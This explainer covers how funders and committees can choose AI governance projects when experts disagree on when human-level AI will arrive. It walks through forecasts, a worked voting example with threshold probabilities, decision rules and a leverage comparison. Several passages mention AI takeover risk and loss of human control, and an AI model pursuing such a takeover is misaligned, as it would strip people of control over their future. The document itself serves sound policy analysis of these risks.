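# Choosing AI safety and governance work when people disagree about when human-level AI will arrive

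## What people disagree about when they forecast human-level AI

AI governance means making laws, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. AI safety is technical research into keeping powerful AI systems reliable and under human control. Governments, charities and companies pay for both, and they have to choose among projects without knowing when AI will match human ability. Some projects are worth funding only if that happens within a few years, while others are worth funding whether it takes three years or thirty. People's guesses about the date therefore affect what they will fund or vote for, and well-informed people make very different guesses.

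A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, best given as a probability distribution. Researchers most often mean human-level AI, which does most economically valuable intellectual work at least as well as people do. Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress. Many writers prefer the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, and each defines it a little differently. Short timelines put arrival within about five years, and long ones put it more than about fifteen years away.

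### Why a single year misleads

Naming a single year for human-level AI leaves out how uncertain the forecaster is. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) describes the early-2026 forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at the AI Futures Project and one of the best-known advocates of short timelines. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and he put 10% of his probability after 2050. His forecast stretches further toward late dates because such AI cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive very late.

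Ord divides Kokotajlo's probability curve by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would be relying on an outcome that Kokotajlo thought would probably not happen.

News outlets have confused a forecast's most likely year with its median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told the story of a runaway acceleration in AI research. When it was published, 2027 was the group's most likely year, but their medians were later. When the group released new estimates, The Guardian and several other outlets compared the old most likely year with a newer central estimate. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) corrects this error. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 in the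 nine months between the two sets of estimates.

Ord, whose own median is 2038, thinks nearly everyone should hold a broad distribution, because experts who know the evidence well still disagree, and a narrow forecast amounts to near-certainty that most of them are wrong. He adds that many of those experts hold broad distributions themselves. The argument from disagreement is weaker if some of the disagreement comes from people not having kept up with the evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many forecasters who shortened their timelines in November 2026 were only catching up with evidence that had been public for months, though his own forecast is not narrow.

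### How the definition moves the date

In the largest survey of AI researchers, the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of people who had presented at leading AI conferences when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 2047, compared with 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare the two figures in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, and add that different framings of a single definition can shift answers by another ten to fifteen years.

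The survey appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the respondents answered in 2023. The delay matters because these forecasts can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the median date for "every task" moved thirteen years earlier and the median for full automation forty-eight years earlier. An official who quotes 2047 today is quoting what researchers thought in 2023, before AI systems could reliably carry out long pieces of work unaided.

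The survey's forecast for AI doing every job is 2116, sixty-nine years after its forecast for AI doing every task. Sarma and colleagues treat the later date as including economic deployment as well as capability. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspects that respondents did not think very carefully, but allows that they may have been thinking of jobs for which customers would insist on a human. If the commenter's suspicion is right, 2116 is mostly an artefact of the questionnaire and should not be used for planning.

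Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Some of them disagree about what benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) show, so a new record score will not settle their argument. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasters who could expect equally fast gains on benchmarks and still disagree about human-level AI, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

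### What "long" used to mean

The meaning of "short" and "long" timelines has changed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described the change in a 2025 essay, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued that extremely advanced AI might come within ten or twenty years, and that preparation should begin immediately because preparing could take decades. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next thirty years, if it came at all, and wanted to focus on bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. In 2016 one author wrote 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

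By 2025, many defenders of long timelines were predicting human-level AI within ten or twenty years, as people with short timelines used to. Someone who expects it in 2040 has no reason to dismiss preparation as a waste, and has time to see a slow project finished. But not everyone has moved to shorter timelines. A commenter on Toner's essay recalled someone asking a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. The physicists laughed, and the reply was "not in our lifetimes". Legislatures and grant committees also include people like this, who may still believe human-level AI will never arrive.

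### The forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts have swung in both directions within a year or so. During 2025, Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to the end of 2030. That October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought AI agents, which carry out multi-step work on their own, would need another decade to work properly. Two months later he had reversed that view. Wiblin (2026) uses this reversal in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* to show how fast the mood changed. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) were reporting earlier dates again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

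The sharpest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Kokotajlo's figure in August was 23%, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog.

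Their main reason was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, whose staff had spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In Kokotajlo's own model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance, so the estimate was a real surprise. But their reasoning relies heavily on one report about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

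These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, a condition that headlines leave out. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, adopted this assumption in August after realising that they had been unclear about whether earlier forecasts allowed for government intervention. The November dates may therefore not be directly comparable with older ones. A legislator who thinks regulation is likely to slow development should expect human-level AI to arrive later than the forecasters state.

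Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, changed position in the same week. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Patel had previously given a median of 2032 for something less demanding, AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Because the new forecast is for more capable AI, Patel's timeline shortened by more than the two years between 2032 and 2030.

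AI's progress in mathematics was much of what persuaded people. In 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, a week after Patel's essay.

Patel argues in several steps that AI that can prove theorems could lead to AI that can automate office work. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer. Much AI research is like that, because a researcher can test whether a change makes a model better at predicting text it has not seen. AI could therefore take over AI research while it is still bad at most other work. The automated research would then make years of progress in one year and produce systems that are capable at all kinds of work.

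Each step has doubters. Patel quotes Ord's objection that AI has begun to automate proof but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields, and replies that AI companies need better training methods far more than new theory. Wiblin cautioned in July that software engineering is only one part of AI research, and that the messier parts could lag by many years. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) distinguishes deductive fields from fields that need experiments to settle questions. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) partly agrees, conceding that a system able to solve Millennium problems still cannot edit Patel's videos and does worse than people at almost everything. AI's mathematical results in 2026 are strong evidence about problems with checkable answers, so they should shift forecasts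 of automated AI research much more than forecasts of automated work in general.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, did not follow Patel. When the two met Kokotajlo for a recorded discussion on 27 November, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Early in 2026 Ord had quoted Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work as 2045, so Erdil's forecast has moved earlier too, though the two thresholds may not match. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) traces the main disagreement to the probability that AI will repeatedly improve AI research and so produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts this at around 20%, Kokotajlo above 50%. The crux is how much improvements in AI can advance AI research while the supply of computer chips stays fixed. Kokotajlo thinks this feedback loop will probably run fast once research is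 fully automated. Erdil thinks the evidence does not yet justify much confidence that it would go through many rounds before stopping.

Both men agreed that the gap between 20% and 50% is not huge, and that with either figure society needs a plan and doesn't have one. They still disagreed about what to do, because Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development.

### Arrival, spread and danger

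People who argue about timelines are often arguing about three separate questions: when the capability will exist, how fast it will spread through the economy, and how dangerous it will be. The disagreement between *AI 2027* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology* involves all three.

Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, makes separate forecasts about AI's capabilities, its effect on employment and its danger. Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* (2026) reports Lin's personal forecast that AI will match or beat the best human experts in almost every field by about the end of 2027. Lin expects the effect on employment to take longer, since replacing physical labour means designing better robots and then building billions of them. Lin also puts the chance that AI eventually removes humanity from the equation at around 20%. Someone could accept the first forecast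 and reject the other two without contradiction.

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander expects the step from human-level to superhuman AI to take less time than the spread of human-level AI through the economy. In most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI exists while many firms have yet to adopt human-level AI. A government that relied on unemployment figures to detect human-level AI would then be waiting for the wrong signal. Sarma and colleagues accordingly suggest that changes in what AI can do should trigger safety and security measures, while observed effects on the labour market should trigger help for workers.

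People who agree on when human-level AI will arrive can still disagree about how dangerous it will be. Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. Patel names two cruxes between Kokotajlo and Erdil. The first is the probability of a sudden acceleration, and the second is how well very capable AI systems would treat people, including how much reassurance to take from the fact that present ones mostly seem nice. Someone who expects human-level AI very soon but isn't worried about how it will treat people may see little need for emergency measures, while someone who doesn't expect it until 2045 may want to start on them now if they think it will be dangerous.

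### Two projects that show why the date matters

Suppose a government has the time and political support for only one of two measures. The first is a law that lets a named official, in an emergency, order a company to stop training a particular model. The second is a permanent public body, with its own staff and computers, that tests new AI systems and reports what they can do.

The case for the halting power depends heavily on short timelines. If a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, a government without such a power may have no lawful way to stop a training run that its own advisers consider reckless. If human-level AI comes in 2040, the same law is much less likely to work well, because it will have been written around today's companies and training methods, and both may have changed. Ord points out that nine years before early 2026, neither large language models nor the design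 behind them existed. Ord also warns that people who sound the alarm over AI may lose their credibility if many years then pass without the transformation they described. If human-level AI does take until 2040, waiting would have done little harm, and a later legislature could have written a better law. A measure like this is timeline-contingent, meaning that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks only if human-level AI arrives within a certain period.

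The testing body, by contrast, looks robust across timelines because its benefits exceed its costs whether human-level AI comes early or late. Leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years, so Sarma and colleagues call for lasting investment in new tests, held outside the companies that build the models. Those tests will still be needed if progress slows. But the body is robust only if it starts quickly. One that spends three years hiring and finding premises would be of little use to a government facing a crisis in 2027, and even a working one would fail if it reported once a year while the systems changed every few months.

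If Kokotajlo and Erdil sat on the committee that has to choose, both could vote for a testing body that opens within months, Kokotajlo because it might catch a dangerous system next year and Erdil because it would still be operating in 2040. They might vote differently on the halting power because they disagree about how likely human-level AI is to arrive soon. Their votes would also depend on how much harm each thought the power could prevent and how much damage it might do if the alarm proved false.

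## A worked example of how a divided committee chooses between two projects

A committee member can turn a forecast into a vote with a little arithmetic. Suppose a project costs c. Its benefits are worth S if timelines turn out to be short and L if they turn out to be long, all in the same units. Someone who gives short timelines a probability of p should support the project when

pS + (1 − p)L > c

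The left-hand side is the benefit this person expects, averaged over the two possibilities. It equals L + p(S − L), so if S is greater than L, the person should vote in favour whenever p is above

p∗ = (c − L) / (S − L)

This is the project's threshold probability. If L exceeds c, the threshold is negative and the project is robust across timelines, meaning that every member should support it whatever they believe about dates. If c lies between L and S, the threshold falls between 0 and 100% and the project is timeline-contingent. If a project is worth more under long timelines than under short ones, the inequality reverses, and a member should support the project only if p is below the threshold.

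Using only two cases is a simplification. Human-level AI might arrive in ten years, which is neither short nor long, and some projects would be most useful then. A fuller calculation would give every arrival date its own probability and benefit, but anyone can check the two-case version by hand.

### Nine members vote

In this hypothetical example, a committee of nine is choosing between the halting power and the testing body. The forecasts, benefits and costs are all invented. The members put the probability of short timelines at 2, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 50, 70 and 90%.

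The halting power is worth 100 under short timelines and nothing under long ones, and it costs 15. Its threshold is 15/100, or 15%. Five of the nine members are above that, so it gets five votes. The testing body also costs 15, but is worth 40 under short timelines and 20 under long ones. Its threshold is (15 − 20)/(40 − 20), or −25%, so it gets all nine votes. The member at 2% expects a benefit of 20.4 from it, nearly all from long timelines, while the member at 90% expects 38, nearly all from short ones. Their vote is an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do but disagree about why.

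The members' average probability is 31.9%. At that probability, the expected net benefit is 16.9 for the halting power and 11.4 for the testing body. The halting power's expected benefit is about 50% higher, yet it fails if a two-thirds majority, or six votes, is required. This is because every vote counts equally, however much the member expects to gain or lose. The five supporters expect net gains totaling 185, while the four opponents expect net losses totaling only 33.

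A simple majority would pass both measures. But if the committee had political support for only one, the halting power would lose to the testing body, even under simple-majority voting. A member should prefer the halting power only if p is above 25%, where both measures have a net benefit of 10. Only four members are above 25%. The member at 20% supports both measures but ranks the testing body higher.

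The nine people in this example disagree only about when human-level AI will arrive, but members of real committees disagree about other things too. *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (Lempert and Turner, 2020) deals with policy disputes in which the parties disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it. Lempert and Turner point out that analysts usually design their tools for a single framing of a decision.

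Such disagreement changes the thresholds. Suppose one member fears that officials would use the halting power against companies they dislike, and so values it at −20 under long timelines. That raises the member's threshold to 35/120, or 29%. Another member thinks that stopping one company would mostly help its rivals, and values the power at only 30 under short timelines, which gives a threshold of 50%. Erdil's probability of about 20% for a runaway acceleration is above the original threshold of 15% but below the first member's 29%. Two people with identical forecasts can therefore vote differently, and persuading someone about dates may not win their vote.

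### Three rules, two winners

The committee might distrust all nine forecasts and want a rule that needs no probabilities. Two well-known rules work from the net benefits alone.

| Option | Net benefit, short timelines | Net benefit, long timelines | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting power | +85 | −15 | −15 | 20 |
| Testing body | +25 | +5 | +5 | 60 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85 |

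Maximin selects the option with the best worst case, which here is the testing body. Its worst outcome is a gain of 5, whereas the halting power's worst outcome is a loss of 15.

Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what a choice yields in a scenario and what the best choice would have yielded there. Under short timelines the testing body yields 25 and the halting power yields 85, so choosing the testing body carries a regret of 60. Under long timelines the testing body gains 5 and the halting power loses 15, so choosing the halting power carries a regret of 20. Minimax regret therefore favours the halting power.

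People call the results of both rules "robust". Maximin protects the committee from a loss, while minimax regret protects it from missing a much better option. If "robust" means that benefits exceed costs in every scenario, only the testing body qualifies. An official who recommends a robust policy should say which meaning they intend.

Expected value, the rule behind the threshold formula, doesn't decide between the projects either, because the result depends on whose probability the committee uses. The halting power has the higher expected value at the average probability of 31.9%, but the testing body leads by 9 to 5 at the middle member's estimate of 20%.

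Maximin and minimax regret both ignore how likely the scenarios are. Even if every member gave short timelines a 1% probability, minimax regret would still select the halting power. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, list faults that the statistician L. J. Savage found in the rule. It can be undemocratic, because a view counts the same however many people hold it. Members can also manipulate the result by lying about how much weight they give different futures, and a very unlikely disaster can dominate the choice. Toby Ord also warns against choosing AI projects by minimising regret.

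Another problem with minimax regret is that adding an option can change which of the existing ones it selects. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, consider this a strong reason not to define a satisfactory option by regret. Suppose someone proposes a slow international treaty that costs 15 and is worth 75 under long timelines and nothing under short ones. Its net benefit of 60 is now the best available result under long timelines, so the halting power's regret there rises from 20 to 75. The testing body's largest regret stays at 60. Minimax regret now selects the testing body, although nobody has learned anything new about either project, and the treaty comes last with a largest regret of 100.

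Mogensen and Thorstad prefer to judge options against a fixed standard of what is good enough, especially when the aim is to avoid a catastrophe. If the planet became uninhabitable and no available policy could have prevented it, the regret would be zero despite the catastrophe.

### How robust decision making works

Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a more elaborate method called robust decision making. They designed it for deep uncertainty, where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value those outcomes. Disputes about AI timelines can involve all three problems.

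The analysis begins with a list of the actions people could take, the uncertain factors outside their control, how one might affect the other, and the standards different parties would use to judge the result. A computer combines these into hundreds to millions of scenarios, and nobody has to treat any of them as a prediction. Analysts calculate the regret of each action in each scenario, then look for an action with small regret across a wide range of futures and under several parties' values.

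Next, the computer searches for plausible futures in which the leading candidate does badly, and people redesign it to cope with those futures. They repeat this until they have an action that fails in few futures, or until they run out of ideas. Finally, they ask how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be before they should choose something else.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. No fixed policy did well in every future, so they tried a target that allowed no increase in pollution per unit of output. A computer search found futures in which cleaner growth in poor countries cost about ten times as much as it had in the past, and in those futures the target made these countries' economies collapse. They then added a "safety valve", which relaxed the target whenever meeting it would cost more than 1% of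 national income.

The new policy had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 scenarios. Policymakers should switch to the best alternative only if they thought each of those 51 was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which would give the 51 a combined probability of about 19%. This is a threshold probability like the committee's 15%, except that the analysts calculated it last, after redesigning the policy, and left the policymakers to judge whether the real probability was higher. The analysts acknowledge that their model was too simple to guide actual environmental policy, but it shows the sequence of steps.

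The method is still in use. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. For AI, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) likewise concludes that governments cannot rely on one forecast of progress through 2030, and proposes conditional controls that officials keep revising.

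### A halting power that waits for a signal

The committee could redesign the halting power similarly. Suppose the law takes effect only once the testing body certifies an agreed danger sign, such as AI doing most of a company's AI research. Drafting the law costs 3, and the other 12 is spent only if it takes effect. Under long timelines, the law doesn't take effect and the committee loses 3. Under short timelines, the testing body might miss the sign, so the benefit falls from 100 to 80. Subtracting the full cost of 15 leaves a net benefit of 65.

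A member should support this version when 65p is greater than 3(1 − p), that is, when p is above 4.4%. Eight of the nine members have forecasts above that, which is enough for a two-thirds majority. At the average forecast, the dormant law has a net benefit of 18.7, compared with 16.9 for the original, even though it sometimes fails when the committee needs it. The members with forecasts of 50, 70 and 90% would still prefer the original, but they would choose the dormant law over nothing.

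People who disagree about the facts can still support the same conditional plan. *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser, 1981) illustrates this with a pollution standard. A regulator thinks the standard will cost a factory $1 million, and the company thinks it will cost $5 million. Both can accept a rule that relaxes the standard if the cost reaches $3 million, because each expects its own estimate to be right. Similarly, a member who expects human-level AI soon expects the dormant law to come into force, and a sceptic expects to pay for little more than the drafting.

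Zeckhauser adds the condition that everyone must trust the later assessment to be fair. The plan breaks down if companies can disguise the facts or officials can overlook them. This is a serious problem for the dormant law because the danger sign would appear inside a company. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was very uncertain, even though METR staff had worked inside the company. A testing body without such access would probably miss the sign more than one time in five.

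### Does counting forecasts bring probabilities back in?

Mogensen and Thorstad compare robust decision making to an election. They imagine an uncertain person as a committee whose members each hold one of the probabilities that the evidence allows. The robust option is the one that the largest share of members find good enough, as in approval voting, where people can vote for as many options as they like.

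Approval voting keeps similar options from splitting the vote. If each of the nine members named a single favourite, the testing body would beat the halting power by five votes to four. But suppose the testing body came in two nearly identical versions, one in a ministry and one at a university. Its supporters might divide three to two, and the halting power would win with four. If members can approve both versions, the testing body's supporters don't have to divide their votes.

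The philosophers' deeper worry is that anyone who counts forecasts has to decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose the nine forecasts are equally good candidates for the truth. Their average is then 31.9%, and a person who believed that figure should maximise expected value, which means choosing the halting power. By counting approvals, the committee would have implicitly relied on a probability and then ignored what it implied. Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply, that the forecasts need not be rival candidates of which exactly one is correct, but they are not sure it will persuade people.

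A real committee can answer this more easily, because its rules give members equal votes regardless of how well they forecast. The testing body's nine votes are therefore good evidence that it can pass, but much weaker evidence that it is the better project.

### Getting past several veto points

Most laws must pass more than one veto point, which is a person or body that can block a measure alone, such as a committee, a chamber of the legislature or a president. Suppose there are four, and each has a 60% chance of approving the halting power. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four approve it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 13%. If each has a 90% chance of approving the testing body, the chance that all four approve it is 66%.

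These figures reverse the ranking by expected value. At the average forecast the halting power's net benefit of 16.9 shrinks to 2.2 once the committee allows for the chance of failure, while the testing body's 11.4 shrinks to 7.5. (This assumes that a failed attempt costs nothing.)

The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this kind of calculation famous in their study of American federal programmes. It made it seem paradoxical that any programme needing many approvals succeeded. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found that this result depended on the model's assumptions, and that its probabilities for each step had no empirical basis. The 60% and 90% used here also have no empirical basis.

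The assumption that the approvals are independent is also doubtful, because politicians belong to the same parties, read the same news and watch what their colleagues do. If all four veto points always decided alike, the halting power's chance of approval would be 60% instead of 13%. If their demands were incompatible, the chance could be zero, even though each would still approve 60% of the time.

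The testing body's chance of passing has a narrower range, from 60% to 90%. Each of the four veto points would refuse it 10% of the time, so together they would stop it between 10% of the time, if their refusals always coincided, and 40%, if their refusals never overlapped. The halting power's chance is at most 60%, so the testing body is at least as likely to pass however the decisions are related. But its advantage in expected value almost disappears if the four veto points always decide alike, with 10.2 for the testing body and 10.1 for the halting power.

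Sponsors can also try again. If they had two independent tries at each veto point, the halting power's chance of passing each one would rise from 60% to 84%, and its chance of passing all of them from 13% to 50%. Zeckhauser describes an American strip-mining law that passed in 1977 on the fourth attempt, after a new administration had backed it and the industry had decided that some law was inevitable.

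That law was one of ten environmental bills from the 1970s that Zeckhauser reviewed. By May 1978 seven had become law, two had failed and one was still under consideration. The outcome was often unclear until the final vote, so the bills could not be sorted simply into feasible and infeasible. All the bills that passed gave some relief to those who would lose by them, and the failed bills on average gave less. A pesticide law, for example, entitled manufacturers and farmers to payment for stock they could no longer sell. Ten bills are a small sample, and concessions were not always enough, since strip-mining bills with relaxed timetables had failed in 1976. Still, the sponsors of a law that lets an official stop training runs might gain votes by offering to compensate any company affected.

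### Do popular projects need help?

A charity deciding which campaign to fund might expect a project everyone likes to go ahead without its help. Suppose the testing body already has a 95% chance of adoption and the charity's money would raise that to 99%. At the average forecast, this adds 4% of 11.4, or 0.46. If the same money would raise the halting power's chance from 5% to 15%, it would add 10% of 16.9, or 1.69, nearly four times as much. The charity should then fund the campaign for the halting power, even though that campaign would still have an 85% chance of failing.

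On these figures the objection is correct, but that depends on how much the money changes each project's chance, which a funder can't tell from how many people support it. If the charity could raise the halting power's chance only from 5% to 7%, it would add 0.34 and do better to help the testing body. A testing body that was popular but stuck at 60%, perhaps because no minister had made time for it, would be a much better cause, since raising its chance to 80% would add 2.3.

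A popular project may also need help after the committee approves it. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that provide value across scenarios, but warn that many preparations may not be ready in time under the shortest timelines. Suppose the testing body opens so late that it is worth only 5 under short timelines instead of 40. Its net benefit at the average forecast falls from 11.4 to 0.2. It is then worth more under long timelines than under short ones, so members should support it only if p is below 33%. The members at 50, 70 and 90% no longer support it, which reduces its votes from nine to six.

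Assuming the body passes, a charity that raised the chance of its opening on time by 15 percentage points would add about 1.7, as much as the campaign for the halting power. The charity might spend the money on recruiting staff or finding computers, which attracts less attention than campaigning for a new law.

### When the sceptics change their minds

Support for a timeline-contingent project can change quickly. If the four most sceptical members all moved to 20%, all nine members would be above the 15% threshold and would vote for the halting power. The committee's average would rise only from 31.9% to 37.8%. The same rise would add no votes if it came from the members at 50, 70 and 90% becoming more certain. The sponsors would reach a two-thirds majority if just one of the members at 10% moved above 15%.

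Even if the halting power got nine votes, the committee would still choose the testing body if it had room for only one project, because the five members at 20% would expect a net benefit of 9 from the testing body and 5 from the halting power.

Real forecasts have moved this far in both directions, as Kokotajlo's did in 2025 and 2026. If the committee member at 20% dropped to 10%, the halting power would have four votes and lose even a simple majority. Its sponsors would benefit from drafting a bill before a majority supports it, because that majority may not last.

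## Whether short timelines deserve extra effort

In late 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, some people in AI governance argued that anyone who expected AGI by 2030 should not rely on national governments. In the United States, changing public opinion and then writing and passing a law would probably take longer than the seven years remaining. They recommended persuading the companies most likely to build AGI, of which there were fewer than fifteen, to take its dangers seriously, and recruiting senior researchers who could contribute immediately. They also thought funders should take more risks, for instance by backing a new organisation with good but not ideal founders instead of waiting two years for better ones. They thought working with governments, training students and building a safety community in China made more sense if AGI came after 2030.

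Governments then moved faster than this argument implied. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a little over four years later. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, though President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. Britain opened an institute to test AI models in 2023, and California passed a law on the most advanced models in 2025.

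The sceptics were more accurate about how strong these measures would be. Their examples of strong regulation included requiring companies to isolate their most advanced models from outside networks during training, and none of these measures required this. But the sceptics gave too little weight to what governments can do without a new law. In October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and the sceptics themselves thought this might make it much harder for China to catch up.

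Comparing the time a measure needs with the time available is still sensible. In 2022, a campaigner with a 2030 deadline had time to influence the AI Act. In December 2026, someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 has about a year, so using existing legal powers is more likely to work in time than passing a new law. But few people can be sure of their deadline. If a forecast is spread over many years, moving its median by two years changes the probability that AGI arrives by any given date by only a few percentage points, which is rarely enough to justify changing plans.

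### Leverage in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Someone dividing their effort among timelines needs to know how likely each one is and its leverage, meaning how much good a unit of effort does if that timeline turns out to be the true one. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, compares three dates for the full automation of AI research and development to dispute the common assumption that leverage is highest under short timelines. People often make that assumption because they expect few others to act in time and think a hurried transition is more dangerous.

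In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI, and better software drives a sudden acceleration. Most industries and governments have made limited use of AI, and no binding treaty on transformative AI exists. Groups working on AI safety are rich from investments in AI companies but cannot spend most of the money in time. By 2035, people have had a decade to get used to today's AI, different companies may lead, and China has a substantial chance of being ahead. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and the acceleration is probably slower, leaving more time to use human-level AI for safety work.

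Forethought then separates two ways of improving the long-term future. One is to make it less likely that AI systems take control of the world from people. The other is to make the future better if they don't, for example by preventing a coup carried out with AI. The formulas are:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without a takeover × probability of avoiding a takeover

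Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator would then control the future. Improving institutions likewise achieves less if AI is likely to overthrow them. People arguing about leverage usually focus on how much they can reduce the risk and leave out how good the future would be if they succeeded.

Two researchers, identified as Mia and Will, separately estimated that value. They measured it by the chance of a near-best future, which they broke into four conditions. Each probability below assumes that no takeover has occurred and that the conditions in the rows above it have been met.

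| Condition | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not control nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with power have good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
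| Value of the future, as the note gives it | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

On these figures the future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one by Mia's estimate, and 54% more by Will's. Forethought rounds this to 30–50%. The 2027 scenario suffers because a fast acceleration makes it easier for a small group to seize power. The 2045 scenario suffers mainly because China is more likely to lead, and both researchers think extreme concentration of power is much likelier there than in the United States. (Multiplying Mia's four figures for 2045 actually gives 0.16, not 0.14. That cuts the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75% but doesn't affect the comparison with 2027.)

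Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the rows about values and reflection, which are the hardest to estimate. If only the top two rows differed between those dates, the 2035 future would be worth 4% more on Mia's figures and 6% more on Will's. Will was particularly unsure about the reflection row. Both researchers initially expected the longest timelines to have the best futures, and they admit they might have ranked the shortest ones first on another day. The 30–50% figure is weak evidence for favouring 2035, but the formula is useful even to someone who rejects every number in the table.

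### One point in 2035 or 1.5 points in 2027

Suppose the future without a takeover is worth 1 in the 2027 scenario and 1.5 in the 2035 scenario, which is roughly Will's ratio. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would add 0.01 × 1.5, or 0.015. To add as much in the 2027 scenario, they would have to reduce the risk by 1.5 points. With Mia's ratio, they would have to reduce it by 1.3 points.

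This compares only leverage, so it settles the choice only for someone who thinks the two dates are equally likely. The break-even point doubles to three percentage points if they think 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, and falls to half a percentage point if they think 2027 is three times as likely as 2035.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers could pass the 1.5-point test. They can start immediately, few people could replace them, and under short timelines there is no time to train more. A funder, however, would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well under short timelines, because new organisations would have no time to open and hire. With more time, a funder can start projects, see which ones work and expand them. A slower acceleration might also give funders time to pay for human-level AI workers, which would be much easier to add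 in large numbers than people.

Resources can also grow in the meantime. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers and funds much work on AI risk, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by 2.1 to 6. Each dollar would not become more effective, because governments and other charities would also be spending more, and the best opportunities might already be taken. The movement could also shrink or change its aims.

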